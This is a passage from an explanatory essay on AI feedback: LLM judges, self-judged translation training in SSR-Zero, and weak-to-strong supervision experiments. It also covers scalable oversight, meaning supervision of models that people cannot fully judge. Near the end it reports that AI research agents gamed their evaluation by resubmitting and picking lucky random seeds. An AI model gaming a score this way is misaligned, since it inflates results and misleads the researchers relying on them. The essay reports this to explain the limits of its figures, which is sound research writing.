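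The two larger judges seem to have been roughly in the human range, and the smallest well below it. The largest looks slightly better than a person, but Lee and colleagues tested the judges only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident, and people would presumably agree more often on those pairs too.

All three judges used the same method and differed only in the model. This suggests that AI feedback was mostly an old idea that had become possible. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern on seven language tasks. Most of the models did poorly when given only a prompt, even with five examples added. With the largest models, five examples were often nearly as good as fine-tuning.

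Human labels could partly make up for a smaller model. Lee and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons, starting from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, and the one for summaries agreed with people about as often as the largest judge did. Learned metrics and RLHF had always needed a large set of labels, but around 2022 using a much larger model became a practical alternative.

The written standard was still a change. Telling a machine what you want in plain language is an obvious idea, but it was of little use for judging text until models could apply the instructions.

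How often a judge agrees with people is an imperfect guide to how useful it is for training. Lee and colleagues trained one summary policy on labels from the bare question and another on labels from detailed instructions with reasoning. The second set of labels agreed with people slightly more often, and the policy trained on it was better, as they had expected. Yet that policy's reward model matched human choices on only 74.2% of pairs, compared with 77.9% for the other. This was a single comparison, so it is hard to interpret.

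An off-the-shelf judge needs no new human ratings, but it arguably still relies on human feedback if it learned to follow instructions from ratings collected earlier.

The objection is partly right, since Constitutional AI began with an assistant trained by RLHF. But a model doesn't need RLHF to judge text. Constitutional AI usually used a base model as the judge, and *SSR-Zero* also started from a base model. Lee and colleagues' judges were trained on general examples of instructions and answers, without reinforcement learning.

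Even a base model has learned from human judgements, because the web is full of reviews, corrections and arguments about what is good. The large practical difference with AI feedback is that developers no longer need to collect judgements for each task. But the origin of the standard is harder to trace, because nobody can list the texts from which a model learned what "harmful" means, whereas a developer can look through 60,000 labels and find out who made them.

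### When a translator uses both kinds of score

*SSR-Zero* makes it possible to compare a model's own judgement with a learned metric. It trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 13,130 sentences, half in English and half in Chinese, without reference translations. The model translated each sentence 16 times and scored every attempt. Training compared each score with the average for the same sentence, so the model had to rank its attempts correctly but didn't have to score them accurately.

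The researchers then repeated the training with other sources of reward. The results are averages of two recent metrics, XCOMET and a large version of CometKiwi, over three test sets:

| Source of the reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| An unchanging copy of the base model | 86.8 | 84.0 |
| The model itself, as it trained | 87.4 | 86.4 |
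| CometKiwi | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| The model itself plus COMET | 88.0 | 87.2 |

The paper also gives scores for training on COMET alone, but they are all identical to its scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro. This looks like a copying error, so it is unclear how much the model's own judgement added to COMET.

The self-trained model came within half a point of the one trained on CometKiwi, even though half of the grade came from a metric related to CometKiwi. The self-trained model's real disadvantage may therefore be smaller than the table suggests, or zero. For the same reason, the small gain from adding COMET could come from metric interference. Two bilingual annotators scored 200 translations in each direction and rated the self-trained model higher than Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, by 85.7 to 82.9 into Chinese and 91.1 to 89.7 into English. They didn't rate the version trained with COMET.

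A translation model that judged its own work as training changed it also did better than one with a fixed judge of the same size, especially when translating into Chinese. The researchers suggest that learning to translate also improved its judgement. This is encouraging, because a judge that changes with the policy could instead have reinforced its own mistakes.

Much of the improvement probably drew on knowledge the model already had. A single example translation in the prompt raised the untrained base model's XCOMET score from 79.1 to 84.4 for translation into Chinese and from 79.5 to 89.4 for translation into English. Training raised the scores to 90.0 and 92.6, so one example was enough for about half of the gain into Chinese and three quarters of the gain into English. In a further test, the CometKiwi score for translation from English into Gujarati, which the model barely knew, rose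 only from 15.0 to 23.5, although the score for Kazakh rose from 16.3 to 79.1.

Researchers were still combining learned metrics with LLM judges in 2026. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) trains a translation system on COMET and on LLM judges written for its task. Supervised systems got higher BLEU scores, which the researchers expected because BLEU wasn't part of the reward. *PEGRL* (2026) uses LLM judges as a check on reinforcement learning. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and XCOMET, a metric not used in training, all rated its translations above those of an earlier system. *PEGRL* acknowledges that this doesn't fully rule out metric-specific effects.

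LLM judges haven't fully replaced learned metrics in translation. Learned metrics are trained on years of human ratings that a small judge lacks, while a judge can apply a requirement that nobody has collected ratings for. Using both makes sense, particularly if they make different mistakes.

### Supervising a model stronger than its judge

Most of the older practices had modest aims, such as saving computation or human labels. AI feedback shares these aims, but Bai and colleagues were also thinking of scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work people may not be able to judge.

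*Constitutional AI* did not test whether AI supervision works when people can't judge the answers themselves, since crowdworkers could tell whether its model's answers were harmful. The paper says such supervision requires a supervising model that keeps up with the abilities of the model it supervises and remains aligned with the developers' goals. It also warns that automated supervision could obscure how decisions are made.

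A more direct test requires a supervisor that is weaker than the model it trains. Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a small model in place of a human supervisor and a large one in place of a future system. The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a large model on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

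The measure is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the test questions right, and the large model gets 90% when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the small model's labels. PGR is then 0.5. It would be 0 if the large model copied the small model exactly, including its mistakes.

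The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used millions of times as much training computation as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap with a supervisor at roughly GPT-2's level. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when they were close in size to their supervisors, and almost nothing with the smallest supervisors.

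Students did worst at predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does and the task most relevant to AI feedback. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues conclude that simple RLHF will probably scale poorly to systems much more capable than people.

Furlanello and colleagues had already trained a network that beat a less accurate teacher, but their students started from random parameters and also learned from the correct labels. Here the student had already learned a great deal before the experiment, and the weak labels served mainly to specify the task, so the teacher's role differed from the one Hinton had in mind.

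Stanton and colleagues had treated low agreement between student and teacher as a failure of distillation. In this experiment, disagreement was desirable when the supervisor was wrong, and larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had gone through the data once, because the student began to learn the mistakes too.

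The most successful remedy on the language tasks came from research on learning with few labels. Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. This is close to self-training. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Confirmation bias was apparently less of a danger than the supervisor's mistakes, presumably because the student knew more. For predicting preferences, extra training on relevant unlabeled text helped, but most of the gap remained.

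The analogy with human supervisors is imperfect. The student had been trained on a lot of text by people who were good at these tasks, whereas a future system may have abilities that no text demonstrates. Such a system would also have been trained on many examples of human error, so it might copy a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied those of a small model.

Later theory supports the idea that weak labels bring out knowledge a model already has. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on weak labels can draw out features the student learned earlier without erasing its other knowledge. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the student's performance depends on how accurate and well calibrated the supervisor is, and that too much training makes the student fit the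 supervisor's errors.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which the newsletter Import AI covered in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better methods. A model with half a billion parameters supervised a student with 4 billion, and the task was again to predict which chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

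Some of the agents' methods combined old ideas with the student's judgement. One method, which recovered 78%, had the student's base model choose between the two answers, using several wordings and both orders. It used these choices to estimate which of the supervisor's labels were wrong, then trained the student on the corrected probabilities. Another method recovered 93%, partly by giving more weight to labels that agreed with a signal from the student's internal activations, much as co-training relies on agreement between two views.

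The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this by picking lucky random seeds, so the figures may be somewhat high. The agents' best method carried over to mathematics and programming. But when the researchers tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which could be chance. The base model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers had asked it only for a single letter, A or B, and think letting it reason first might work better.
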